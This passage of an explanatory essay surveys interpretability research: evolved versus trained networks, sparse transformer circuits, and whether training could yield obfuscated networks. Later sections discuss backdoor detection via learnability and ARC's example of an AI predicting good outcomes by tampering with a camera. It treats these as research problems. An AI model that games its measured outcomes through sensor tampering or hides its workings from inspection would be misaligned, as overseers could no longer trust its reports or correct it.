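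In the evolved network, the neurons' pictures become symmetric in the early layers and stay that way. Separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden neurons' pictures are an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of the face match only in the final output. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network builds the left and right sides separately, although one mechanism could build both. It is entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other.

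They also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight they tried distorted the picture with no recognisable meaning. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swings the stem from side to side, while in the trained one, weights that change the apple's size also alter the stem.

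The behavior of linear networks suggests a possible objection, that the trained network contains the same tidy parts in rotated form. Kumar and colleagues tested this by redrawing the hidden layers along their principal components, the directions in which activity varies most, but the pictures became only slightly more orderly. They also changed groups of weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on any choice of rotation. The evolved skull still changed in sensible ways, while the trained one still lost its structure. These results make a hidden rotation unlikely, though they don't rule out a tidy description of some other kind.

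The result also doesn't depend on the evolved network's unusual mix of activation functions, which includes sines and bell curves. Networks that used only ReLU were disorderly too. Their hidden pictures contain fine, erratic patterns that cancel out by the final layer, much like the two routes in the earlier example, but on a small scale.

### How much the skull shows

The comparison shows that readable weights existed in this architecture and that gradient descent found others with nearly the same outputs. Few experiments hold the function so nearly fixed. But the function that draws the skull is tiny, and training did not reward symmetry. A network with enough neurons can reach just as low a loss by drawing the two sides separately. A network that had to draw thousands of different faces might gain more from using a single mechanism for both sides. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing this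 but have not done so.

The skull network's training was also unusual. Each step used every pixel, so there was no noise from small batches, which helps select among equal solutions in the linear theory. The listed settings also don't include weight decay, which drove the modular-addition network from memorising to a rule. The skull result therefore shows what plain gradient descent does, but it is weaker evidence about training with the usual noise and regularisation.

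The evolved network had an advantage because human readers were in effect part of the search. People chose its ancestors at every step, and people tend to like symmetry and pictures that vary in interesting ways. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th rounds, long before anything that looked like a skull, and later generations inherited it.

Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm, without human guidance, to reproduce a Picbreeder image as a fixed target. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that aiming at a fixed target matters more than using gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues accept this and don't claim that gradient descent must always produce fractured networks.

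Their evidence about language models is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese, which could mean that it had separate mechanisms for counting different things. GPT-4 gets both right, which could mean that the mechanisms merged or that there are still several and all of them now work, and we can't tell which from the outputs.

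*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) later tested whether the difference has practical effects by repeatedly fine-tuning both kinds of network on part of their inputs and measuring how much they forgot about the rest. Over 20 cycles, the orderly networks got slightly worse, while the networks trained by gradient descent consistently forgot much faster. They forgot far less when the new task only rescaled the output, a change any layered network can make easily. So two networks with the same outputs can behave differently after further training, as Furman argued in distinguishing programs from functions.

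A preference for order may have to be added to training. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries to learn an extra loss function that rewards regular hidden patterns like those of the Picbreeder networks. It notes that nobody yet understands mechanistically what separates orderly networks from fractured ones.

Architecture also affects whether training finds readable weights. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) compares fractured solutions with compositional ones, in which parts do separate jobs. The share of random starting points that led to a compositional solution was highest near one combination of width and depth and fell in every direction away from it. Yet at every size tested, the compositional solutions were flatter than the fractured ones, meaning the loss rose less steeply around them. If training always went to the flattest solution, it would have found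 compositional ones at every size. This weakens the case that a preference for large regions of weight space is enough to produce readable weights.

### How far equally good networks differ

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) compared 3,400 networks, far more than the few pairs in the skull study. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and feeds its hidden activity back into itself. They trained these networks on four tasks: storing bits, comparing two values across a delay, producing a sine wave, and keeping track of a position from a series of movements. They trained 50 networks at a time from different random starts until the networks reached the same low error. They then measured how much the networks differed in their weights, in how their hidden activity changed over time, and in their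 behaviour on sequences twice as long as those in training.

| Change | Differences in hidden activity | Differences in weights | Differences on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | smaller | larger | smaller |
| Stronger feature learning | smaller | larger | larger |
| Wider network | smaller | smaller | smaller |
| Penalty that favours sparse or low-rank weights | smaller | smaller | smaller |

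On harder tasks, fewer ways of processing the sequence seem to work, but the weights that implement them are more scattered. Huang and Rajan suggest that these weights occupy thinner slices of a space with more relevant dimensions, so they lie further apart. Feature learning also moves the weights further from their random starting points.

Some of the spread in the weights may be superficial. Huang and Rajan's distance between weight matrices ignores how the neurons are numbered. But these networks use tanh, so reversing a neuron's sign along with all its connections also leaves the outputs unchanged. A distance that corrects only for numbering would count the original and reversed networks as different.

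Networks that did equally well in training could give different answers on longer sequences, so some of the differences inside them correspond to differences in what they compute. Fifty networks could also be nearly identical and all unreadable. Still, when networks have similar activity, an explanation of how one processes a sequence has a good chance of applying to the others, even if their individual weights look unrelated.

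### Transformers with most weights at zero

Sparsity made the recurrent networks more alike. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used much stronger sparsity to make transformers readable. Their work also tests Furman's prediction about tighter constraints.

Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

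To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an automatic procedure removed as many parts of the model as it could, freezing each removed part at its average value. It kept the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The remaining parts are the circuit for the task, and its size is the number of connections in it.

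The circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with a comparable loss on general Python code. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron in an early layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. That value determines the answer.

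Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average gets diluted as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long enough nested list would make the model close only one bracket. Predicting a mistake that nobody had yet seen is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone.

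Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model worse. Making the model larger improves both circuit size and performance, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method ever to produce a frontier model. Even in the small models, the circuits for harder tasks contain neurons that do several jobs. Three of the simplest-looking circuits each took a researcher about a day to interpret.

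### What equal loss leaves open

The two skull networks had nearly the same outputs at every pixel, while the sparse and dense transformers only had a similar average loss, which is a much looser match. The transformers could be good at different things, and the model with the smaller circuit might do the task more crudely. Pruning both models to the same loss on each task partly addresses this, but two circuits with equal loss can still give different outputs on particular examples.

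There is some evidence that the two kinds of model compute similar functions. Gao and colleagues found that text that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starts. Dense models of similar ability also make mistakes on long nested lists, which suggests that they use averaging too.

The experiment shows that a model can reach a given level of ability with readable circuits, and that ordinary training to that level produced circuits many times larger. It doesn't show which weights ordinary training picks among those that compute the same function. A sparse model is one possible setting of a very wide network's weights. Trained without the limit on nonzero weights, a network that wide would presumably reach a lower loss and compute a different function.

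Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with simple translations between the two models' activity at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second edit, about when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, but they offer a way to use a readable model to study an ordinary one.

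### Doubts about the small circuits

Drori repeated the experiment in 2026 with models trained on short children's stories. On two tasks about matching pronouns to names, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found several signs that they didn't reflect what the full model was doing.

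Drori made up a nonsense task in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to learn this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that was over 95% accurate. Pruning can evidently build a circuit for a new purpose out of whatever the model contains, although this one took more parts than the real pronoun task, which needed about 10.

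In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names in a sentence. Drori pruned using only sentences that paired a man with a woman, where a shortcut also gives the right answer: choose the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on such sentences and 81% when both people had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits did rely on it, and they were almost always wrong when the genders matched. Repeated pruning runs on the same model, differing only in random seed, produced circuits that behaved in completely different ways on these sentences.

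These failures are a problem with the pruning, not necessarily with sparse training. Drori also set removed parts to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but, as Drori acknowledges, possibly less faithful ones. The results still weaken the 16-fold figure as a measure of readability, since a circuit can be small partly because pruning has changed how the model does the task. A stricter test would remove the other parts in many combinations, as the work on parameter decomposition does. This criticism does not apply to the prediction about long lists, which Gao and colleagues confirmed on the unpruned model.

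### Reading single weights

A method that doesn't start from a task avoids some of these problems. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when each nonzero weight matters across ordinary text. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules that might describe those places. For example, one weight matters at the words "import" and "from" in Python code.

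To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. A good rule must recover at least 75% of the lost performance this way, and restoring the weight everywhere else must recover no more than 25%. The rule must also apply to at most half of all positions, which excludes rules that are nearly always true. The strict version of the test repeats the measurement on ten new passages and counts a weight only if its average score is reliably high.

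| Model | Weights that pass on one new sample of text | Weights that pass the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse, children's stories (Drori) | 17% | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories (Drori) | 9% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia, 70 million weights) | 5% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture and training data. Between them, sparsity raised the strict rate about sixfold. The four models ranked in the same order when different language models wrote the rules, although the rates moved by up to 30 percentage points. But even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. Some of them may matter in ways the rules couldn't express, since the rules can refer only to nearby words and not to meaning.

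A passing rule is also only part of an explanation, because it specifies when a weight matters but not what the weight does there or how it works with the others. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied one neuron that responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. They found that separate weights handle numbers with one, two and three digits. Someone would still have to assemble thousands of such facts to explain the model.

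### Neurons in ordinary models

The low rates for dense models might only mean that single weights are the wrong thing to examine. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found small circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained to be readable. The task was subject-verb agreement, as in "the athlete that the managers like does". About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and a circuit of about 200 reproduced almost the whole effect.

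In this test, individual neurons did about as well as the features from sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a model's activity in more interpretable terms. Many researchers had trained these autoencoders because they assumed individual neurons were too hard to interpret. Earlier comparisons had underrated neurons partly because they used the output of each block of neurons, after a matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits measured there were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues suspect that neurons work better before the mixing because the activation function acts on each one separately, which encourages training to align concepts with individual neurons. This pressure, which linear networks lack, suggests that ordinary training does favour some rotations that are easier to read.

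Their test, however, freezes everything outside the circuit at its average value, so it could have some of the weaknesses that Drori found in pruned circuits. Subject–verb agreement is also a simple behaviour, and a list of 200 neurons that control it doesn't explain how they do so. But Arora and colleagues also studied a question that requires working out which state a city is in and then naming that state's capital. They found small groups of neurons that represent the state, and changing the activity of those neurons changed the answer.

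The connections between interpretable parts can still be misleading. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* rewrites a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights as direct connections between words, positions, interpretable features and outputs. The original model fits about 331 million of these connections into its weights by passing them all through a channel only 256 numbers wide. The strongest connection from the word fragment "IN" to an output is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection only makes predictions worse, but it remains after training because other parts of the model outweigh it.

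Useful and harmful connections occur at every strength, so a reader who began with the strongest could easily start with noise. Each connection's measured effect on the predictions is a better guide. Removing the 70% with the least effect raises the loss by only 0.01, but that still leaves about 99 million connections, over 30 times the number of weights they are supposed to explain. The researchers suspect a better choice of features would shorten the list, but they haven't found one yet.

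## Whether ordinary training could produce an obfuscated network

The skull network trained by gradient descent is disorganised, and the connections in the one-layer language model are full of noise. Both are unreadable for now, but nobody has shown that an efficient method couldn't explain either of them. Cryptographers try to build obfuscated programs on purpose, and their definitions help us judge whether training could produce an obfuscated network by accident.

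### What an obfuscator does

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, describe an obfuscator as a kind of efficient compiler that turns a program into another that computes the same function but is "unintelligible" in some sense. The obfuscator makes random choices, so running it twice on the same program can produce different code.

The hard part is defining "unintelligible". The most demanding definition, "virtual black box", requires that anything a person could efficiently work out from the new program's code, they could also work out by running it on inputs of their choice. Barak and colleagues prove that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. For some specially designed functions, feeding the code into another program reveals a secret that running the program would not.

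Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker requirement. If someone secretly picks one of two programs that have the same length and compute the same function, and obfuscates it, no efficient method should be able to tell which one it was much better than by guessing. For example, one program might add modulo 113 by looking up the answer in a table, and the other by adding angles, with padding to make them equally long. After obfuscation, nobody could tell which method the original program used. Nanda and colleagues identified this kind of fact from the weights of their network.

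The obfuscated adder hides how it gets its answers, but what it computes may still be obvious. There are only 12,769 pairs of inputs, so anyone can run them all and notice that the answers fit "(a+b)%113". With a much larger set of inputs, obfuscation might hide what the program computes as well.

Suppose the original program takes 10,000 bits, the obfuscator takes a million, and a 256-bit seed determines all the obfuscator's random choices. Someone turns the obfuscated program into a network whose weights fill ten billion bits. The network's function complexity is at most about 10,000 bits. Its weights can be described in only about a million bits, because the original program, the obfuscator and the seed are enough to regenerate them. But rounding and bzip2 would not find that description, and estimates based on volume would probably be high, since a small change to almost any step could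 spoil the output.

The explanation length is also low, provided a person can follow the original program, because a complete explanation only has to give that program, the obfuscator and the seed used to produce the network. All three measures are defined by the shortest description that exists, so a network can score low on all three even if nobody has a practical way to find those descriptions.

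### A short description that nobody can find

A pseudorandom generator is the simplest example of this gap. It stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) uses the example of strings of 10¹⁰ bits, or 1.25 gigabytes. If the generator's code takes 10,000 bits and the seed takes 256, together they describe the string in 10,256 bits, about a millionth of its length.

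Someone who has the string but not the seed will almost certainly fail to compress it with gzip, as happens with nearly all strings. If gzip succeeded noticeably more often on the generator's strings, it would be an efficient test for distinguishing them from coin flips, and the generator is supposed to defeat every such test. Knowing the generator's code doesn't help much, because there are 2²⁵⁶ seeds, about 10⁷⁷, and a computer that tried a billion billion every second would need roughly 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all. As *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* puts it, an observer with limited computing power "would never discover this fact".

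"Compressible" can therefore mean that a short description exists or that an efficient method can find one. A network that stores this string in its weights is compressible only in the first sense. The earlier network that stored the digits of an unfamiliar number was a milder case, because somebody might have found the right formula by trying short ones one after another.

All this assumes that pseudorandom generators exist. Cryptographers rely on them, but nobody has proved that any generator is secure against every efficient test. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

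*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) divides the information in data into structure that an observer could learn within a given amount of time, called epiplexity, and the randomness that remains. For any observer limited to polynomial time, the output of a secure generator has almost the maximum amount of randomness and almost no learnable structure. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the same output is nearly all pattern.

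Epiplexity, the measure Gauderis and colleagues suggested, can help distinguish obfuscated networks from readable ones. But it can't distinguish a network that stores a pseudorandom string from one that stores real coin flips, even though only the first has a short explanation. Epiplexity is designed for observers with limited computing power, and no such observer can tell the two strings apart.

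### Functions that training cannot learn

The main reason to think that training could never produce anything so obscure is that gradient descent can't learn some functions that have short programs. One example is a pseudorandom function, which computes an output from an input and a secret key of, say, 256 bits. Nobody who sees only the inputs and outputs can efficiently tell it from a table filled in by coin flips.

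Furman points out that no learner running in polynomial time can learn such a function from examples, because the learner would break the cryptography. Suppose training produced a network that correctly predicted the function's yes/no output on 60% of new inputs. We could then take an unknown source of outputs, train a network on some of them and test it on 10,000 others. The network would get about 6,000 right if the source were the pseudorandom function, but only about 5,000, give or take 50, if it were coin flips. This would be an efficient way to tell the two apart, and the cryptography assumes that no such test exists. Gradient descent runs in polynomial time, so it can't learn the function.

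Networks can compute these functions, since a person could write the key into the weights. Bayesian sampling, which draws random weights until a draw fits the data, would eventually find such weights. It wouldn't need many examples, because if we already know the function but not its key, each yes/no example rules out about half the remaining wrong keys, and 300 examples almost certainly leave only the right one. But searching 2²⁵⁶ keys would take too long.

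This is a clear exception to the idea that training behaves like a lottery over weights. Mingard and colleagues could not have found it in their experiments, because they used only tasks that networks could learn through training. Furman thinks there is a good chance that a Bayesian account explains about 80% of how training behaves, and that the rest depends on how learning proceeds step by step.

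Parities are also hard for gradient descent, for a different reason. Suppose 25 of 50 yes/no inputs are chosen in secret, and the correct output is "yes" when an odd number of the chosen inputs are yes. No cryptography protects this set. Each example gives one equation about which inputs belong to it, and around 60 error-free examples are usually enough to solve for it with school algebra (using the rule that 1 + 1 = 0).

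Gradient descent fails because a nearly correct guess at the inputs in a parity does no better than a completely wrong one. A guess that includes 24 of the 25 inputs agrees with the correct answer on exactly half of all possible combinations of input values, and so does a guess that includes none of them. The slope of the loss therefore provides almost no information about how to change the weights, and the network has to find nearly the whole set by luck. Small sets are much easier to find, since there are only 19,600 ways to choose three inputs from 50.

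What the network has already learned also matters. If the task gives some credit for the parity of one input, then two, then three, the network can learn the full parity one input at a time. Furman mentions research on "leap complexity", which studies such obstacles and suggests that what gradient descent learns early affects what it can learn later. In Bayesian sampling, earlier draws don't affect later ones.

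### Easy functions with obscure weights

Training can't learn cryptographic functions, but that doesn't show it can't produce an obfuscated network. Obfuscation depends on how a network's weights compute its function, while the limits on learning restrict which functions training can reach.

Both hard functions can have readable networks. Given a network that computes the parity of 25 secret inputs, we can find those inputs by flipping each of the 50 inputs in turn and seeing which flips change the output. A network for a pseudorandom function might store its key in a single row of weights. Someone who saw only the outputs couldn't work out the key, but someone who read the weights could copy it.

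A function that is easy to learn can also be computed by an unreadable network. Gradient descent can learn addition modulo 113, and an obfuscator could turn a program for the same sum into a network that hides how it computes the answer. Both networks would have the same outputs and the same loss. A theorem about which functions training can learn doesn't distinguish between them, so it can't rule out training producing the obfuscated one.

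There are better reasons to doubt that ordinary training would produce an obfuscated network. Weights that conceal their workings probably need precise tuning, as noted earlier, and so occupy very little of weight space. Ordinary training also doesn't reward concealment, and weight decay discourages large amounts of machinery that the task doesn't need. Obfuscation has also been extremely inefficient. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, wrote that simple calculations took several days and enormous blocks of code. A network with a fixed number of weights that has to answer in a fraction of a second could not run anything like that.

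The overhead of those obfuscators is weaker evidence than it looks that training won't produce an obfuscated network, because they had to work on any program and come with a security proof. A particular computation, such as an ordinary cipher, can take little compute to run and still be very hard to unravel. Training might come across such a computation without the overhead of a general method. People can deliberately build networks that hide a property from inspection, but this doesn't show that training on an ordinary task would do the same.

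If training can learn a function, an investigator can usually learn it too, by running the original network on many inputs and training a new one on its answers. They might hold most of the new network's weights at zero to make it easier to read. If this works, they get a readable account of what the original computes and can check whether the two networks agree, but they don't learn how the original gets its answers.

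Even so, a copy can be useful. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* for classes of functions that are "efficiently PAC learnable". For these classes, an efficient learner can, with high probability, get approximately the right function from random examples. Suppose someone alters a function from such a class at one randomly chosen input, and perhaps at a few others, and the altered function still belongs to the class. A defender receives the program and an input, and has to say whether the input is the altered one.

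The defender can train a copy on random inputs, using the program's answers as labels. These examples will probably contain no altered answers, so the copy will usually disagree with the program on the input whose answer was altered. The defender can do this even if the program is thoroughly obfuscated, because they never have to read it.

Christiano and colleagues also show that a class can be defendable in this sense without being learnable. Their theorem that learnable classes are defendable is reassuring about small hidden exceptions, but it assumes a learner that is guaranteed to work for every function in the class, and gradient descent has no such guarantee for large networks. Gradient descent often learns very well in practice, but that is a weaker basis for ruling out a rare and harmful exception.

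### Learning the explanation alongside the network

ARC also uses its idea of building an explanation alongside the network to address obfuscation. It argues that if training can find an obfuscated network, training could probably have found an explanation of that network too.

The argument comes from a safety problem described in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, in which an AI predicts what a camera will show after each action it might take. It may predict a smiling face because a person will be there and happy, or because somebody will tamper with the camera. If the AI looks for actions with good predicted results, it might choose tampering. ARC hopes to prevent this by detecting which mechanism produced a prediction.

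Benton, in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, separates two things this could mean:

1. For a given model, there is an efficient algorithm that takes an input and reports which mechanism the model uses on it.
2. There is one efficient algorithm that takes any model and produces the algorithm described in (1).

The first claim is only that a suitable detector exists for each model. The second implies the first but is much stronger, because it adds that we can construct the detector from the model.

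The ARC post's author replied to Benton that the second claim is implausible as it stands, because the model could be an obfuscated circuit, which by definition no efficient algorithm can take apart. The author doesn't think this ruins the plan, because gradient descent should find the de-obfuscation as easily as it finds the obfuscated circuit.

The author therefore prefers a modified claim, in which the algorithm also receives an advice string that is no harder to learn than the model, though the author adds that this condition isn't exactly right. For the obfuscated network with ten billion bits of weights, the advice could be the original program, the obfuscator and the seed, which total about a million bits.

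ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* supposes that an explanation of some behaviour of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, never needs more than 175 billion numbers. If training tried every possible model, trying every possible explanation would take no longer than training did. If training instead made small random changes and kept the good ones, the same reasoning would have to hold at each step, so that whenever a small change improved the model, an equally small change would be enough to update the explanation. ARC thinks that if the argument works for this kind of search, it very plausibly works for gradient descent too.

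The argument is convincing for exhaustive search, because a search through all programs in order of length would reach the 10,000-bit original long before the ten-billion-bit obfuscated version. But it has a serious gap when applied to gradient descent, as parities show. It takes only 50 bits to specify which of 50 inputs belong to the secret set, yet gradient descent can't find them, although it regularly finds good settings for billions of weights. The number of bits needed to describe something is therefore a poor guide to how easily gradient descent can find it. Gradient descent could fail to find an explanation even if it were far shorter than the network.

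The search also needs a way to score explanations, as the loss scores the network. ARC treats this as a separate unsolved problem, and argues that given a formal definition of an explanation and a program that checks one, finding explanations becomes a well-defined search. That is fair, but the choice of score could determine whether the search is feasible. If a score gave no credit for partly correct explanations, gradient descent would get no useful signal, just as when it tries to learn a parity function.

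ARC also gives a case where an explanation is longer than the thing it explains. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours, under rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. A regularity in the grid's behaviour might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits to describe than the rules do.

Here ARC counts computing steps instead of bits. A pattern such as a glider, a small shape that travels across the grid, can cause a noticeable regularity only if it appears by chance fairly often. If it appears in about one in a million random starting positions, a search through a few million will probably find it, and the simulation has to run at least that many for the pattern to matter. The revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computing steps than finding the model and running it. ARC calls this plausible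 and says only that it knows of no clear counterexample.

### Prime numbers as a test case

The hardest example ARC has found comes from testing whether a number is prime. To test a number n, Fermat's test picks a random smaller number a, multiplies n copies of a together, and divides the product by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. For n = 7 and a = 2, the product is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2, so 7 passes. For n = 15 and a = 2, the product is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8, so 15 fails.

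Every prime passes, and nearly every other number fails for some choice of a. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, of which there are only 43 below a million. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes for every a because of a coincidence: 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are the three prime factors minus one. (The general rule also requires that no prime factor occurs twice. ARC leaves this out, and without it 9 would wrongly count as a Carmichael number.)

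A number can therefore pass Fermat's test for two different reasons. In the analogy, a prime is like a real smiling face and a Carmichael number is like a tampered camera. If an AI used the test to search for a prime with some other property, and that property was rare among primes but common among other numbers, the AI might well return a Carmichael number.

Better tests can tell the two apart. The Rabin–Miller test uses the fact that when n is prime, only 1 and −1 have squares that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 561, the test starts with 2^560 and repeatedly halves the exponent. Both 2^560 and 2^280 leave a remainder of 1, but 2^140 leaves 67. Since the square of 67 also leaves a remainder of 1, 561 can't be prime.

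Another test, a randomised version of one called AKS, replaces a with a + X, where X is an unknown. When n is prime, multiplying out (a + X)ⁿ gives only aⁿ + Xⁿ modulo n, because n divides the coefficients of all the other terms. When n is 4, one of the middle terms is 6a²X², and 4 doesn't divide 6. The full expansion is far too long when n is large, so the test treats some small power of X as 1, which keeps the expression short. A number that isn't prime will still fail the test with high probability.

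Benton's first claim therefore holds for primes, since an efficient algorithm can report why a number passed. But nobody has an automatic way to get from Fermat's test to one of the better ones. The better tests are also somewhat more complicated, so a learner might find Fermat's and never find the others. Mathematicians themselves knew Fermat's test but didn't find the better ones until the 1970s. As ARC says, a general method that made the improvement without using any facts about numbers would be very hard to find.

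The advice string might make this easier. Someone could describe a better test by pointing to parts of Fermat's test and saying how to change them, for example "replace a with a + X". If that description were shorter than Fermat's test, finding it might be no harder than finding Fermat's test. ARC thinks such a description could exist, particularly for AKS, but accepts that one problem might still be easier for gradient descent than the other.

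Fermat's test is not itself obfuscated, since it takes three lines to explain and a person with a calculator can follow every step. But those steps don't show why a particular number passed. The example therefore casts doubt on the idea that a learner that finds a mechanism can also find a way to tell its cases apart, but it is little evidence about whether training produces networks whose steps nobody can follow. ARC also suggests that the example may be unlike camera tampering, because being prime is more like a bare fact about a number, with little internal structure, while a model that predicts faces presumably represents people and cameras in detail.

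At the time of the post, ARC knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known method could efficiently distinguish. Even so, the author gave only about a 20% chance that the claim "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" has a formal version that is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. The claim covers every possible circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory and much else. The lack of counterexamples is also weaker evidence when nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for other people to look for any.

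That estimate is about whether a detector always exists. Learning one alongside the model is a further step, and the author was still worried about it in the reply to Benton.
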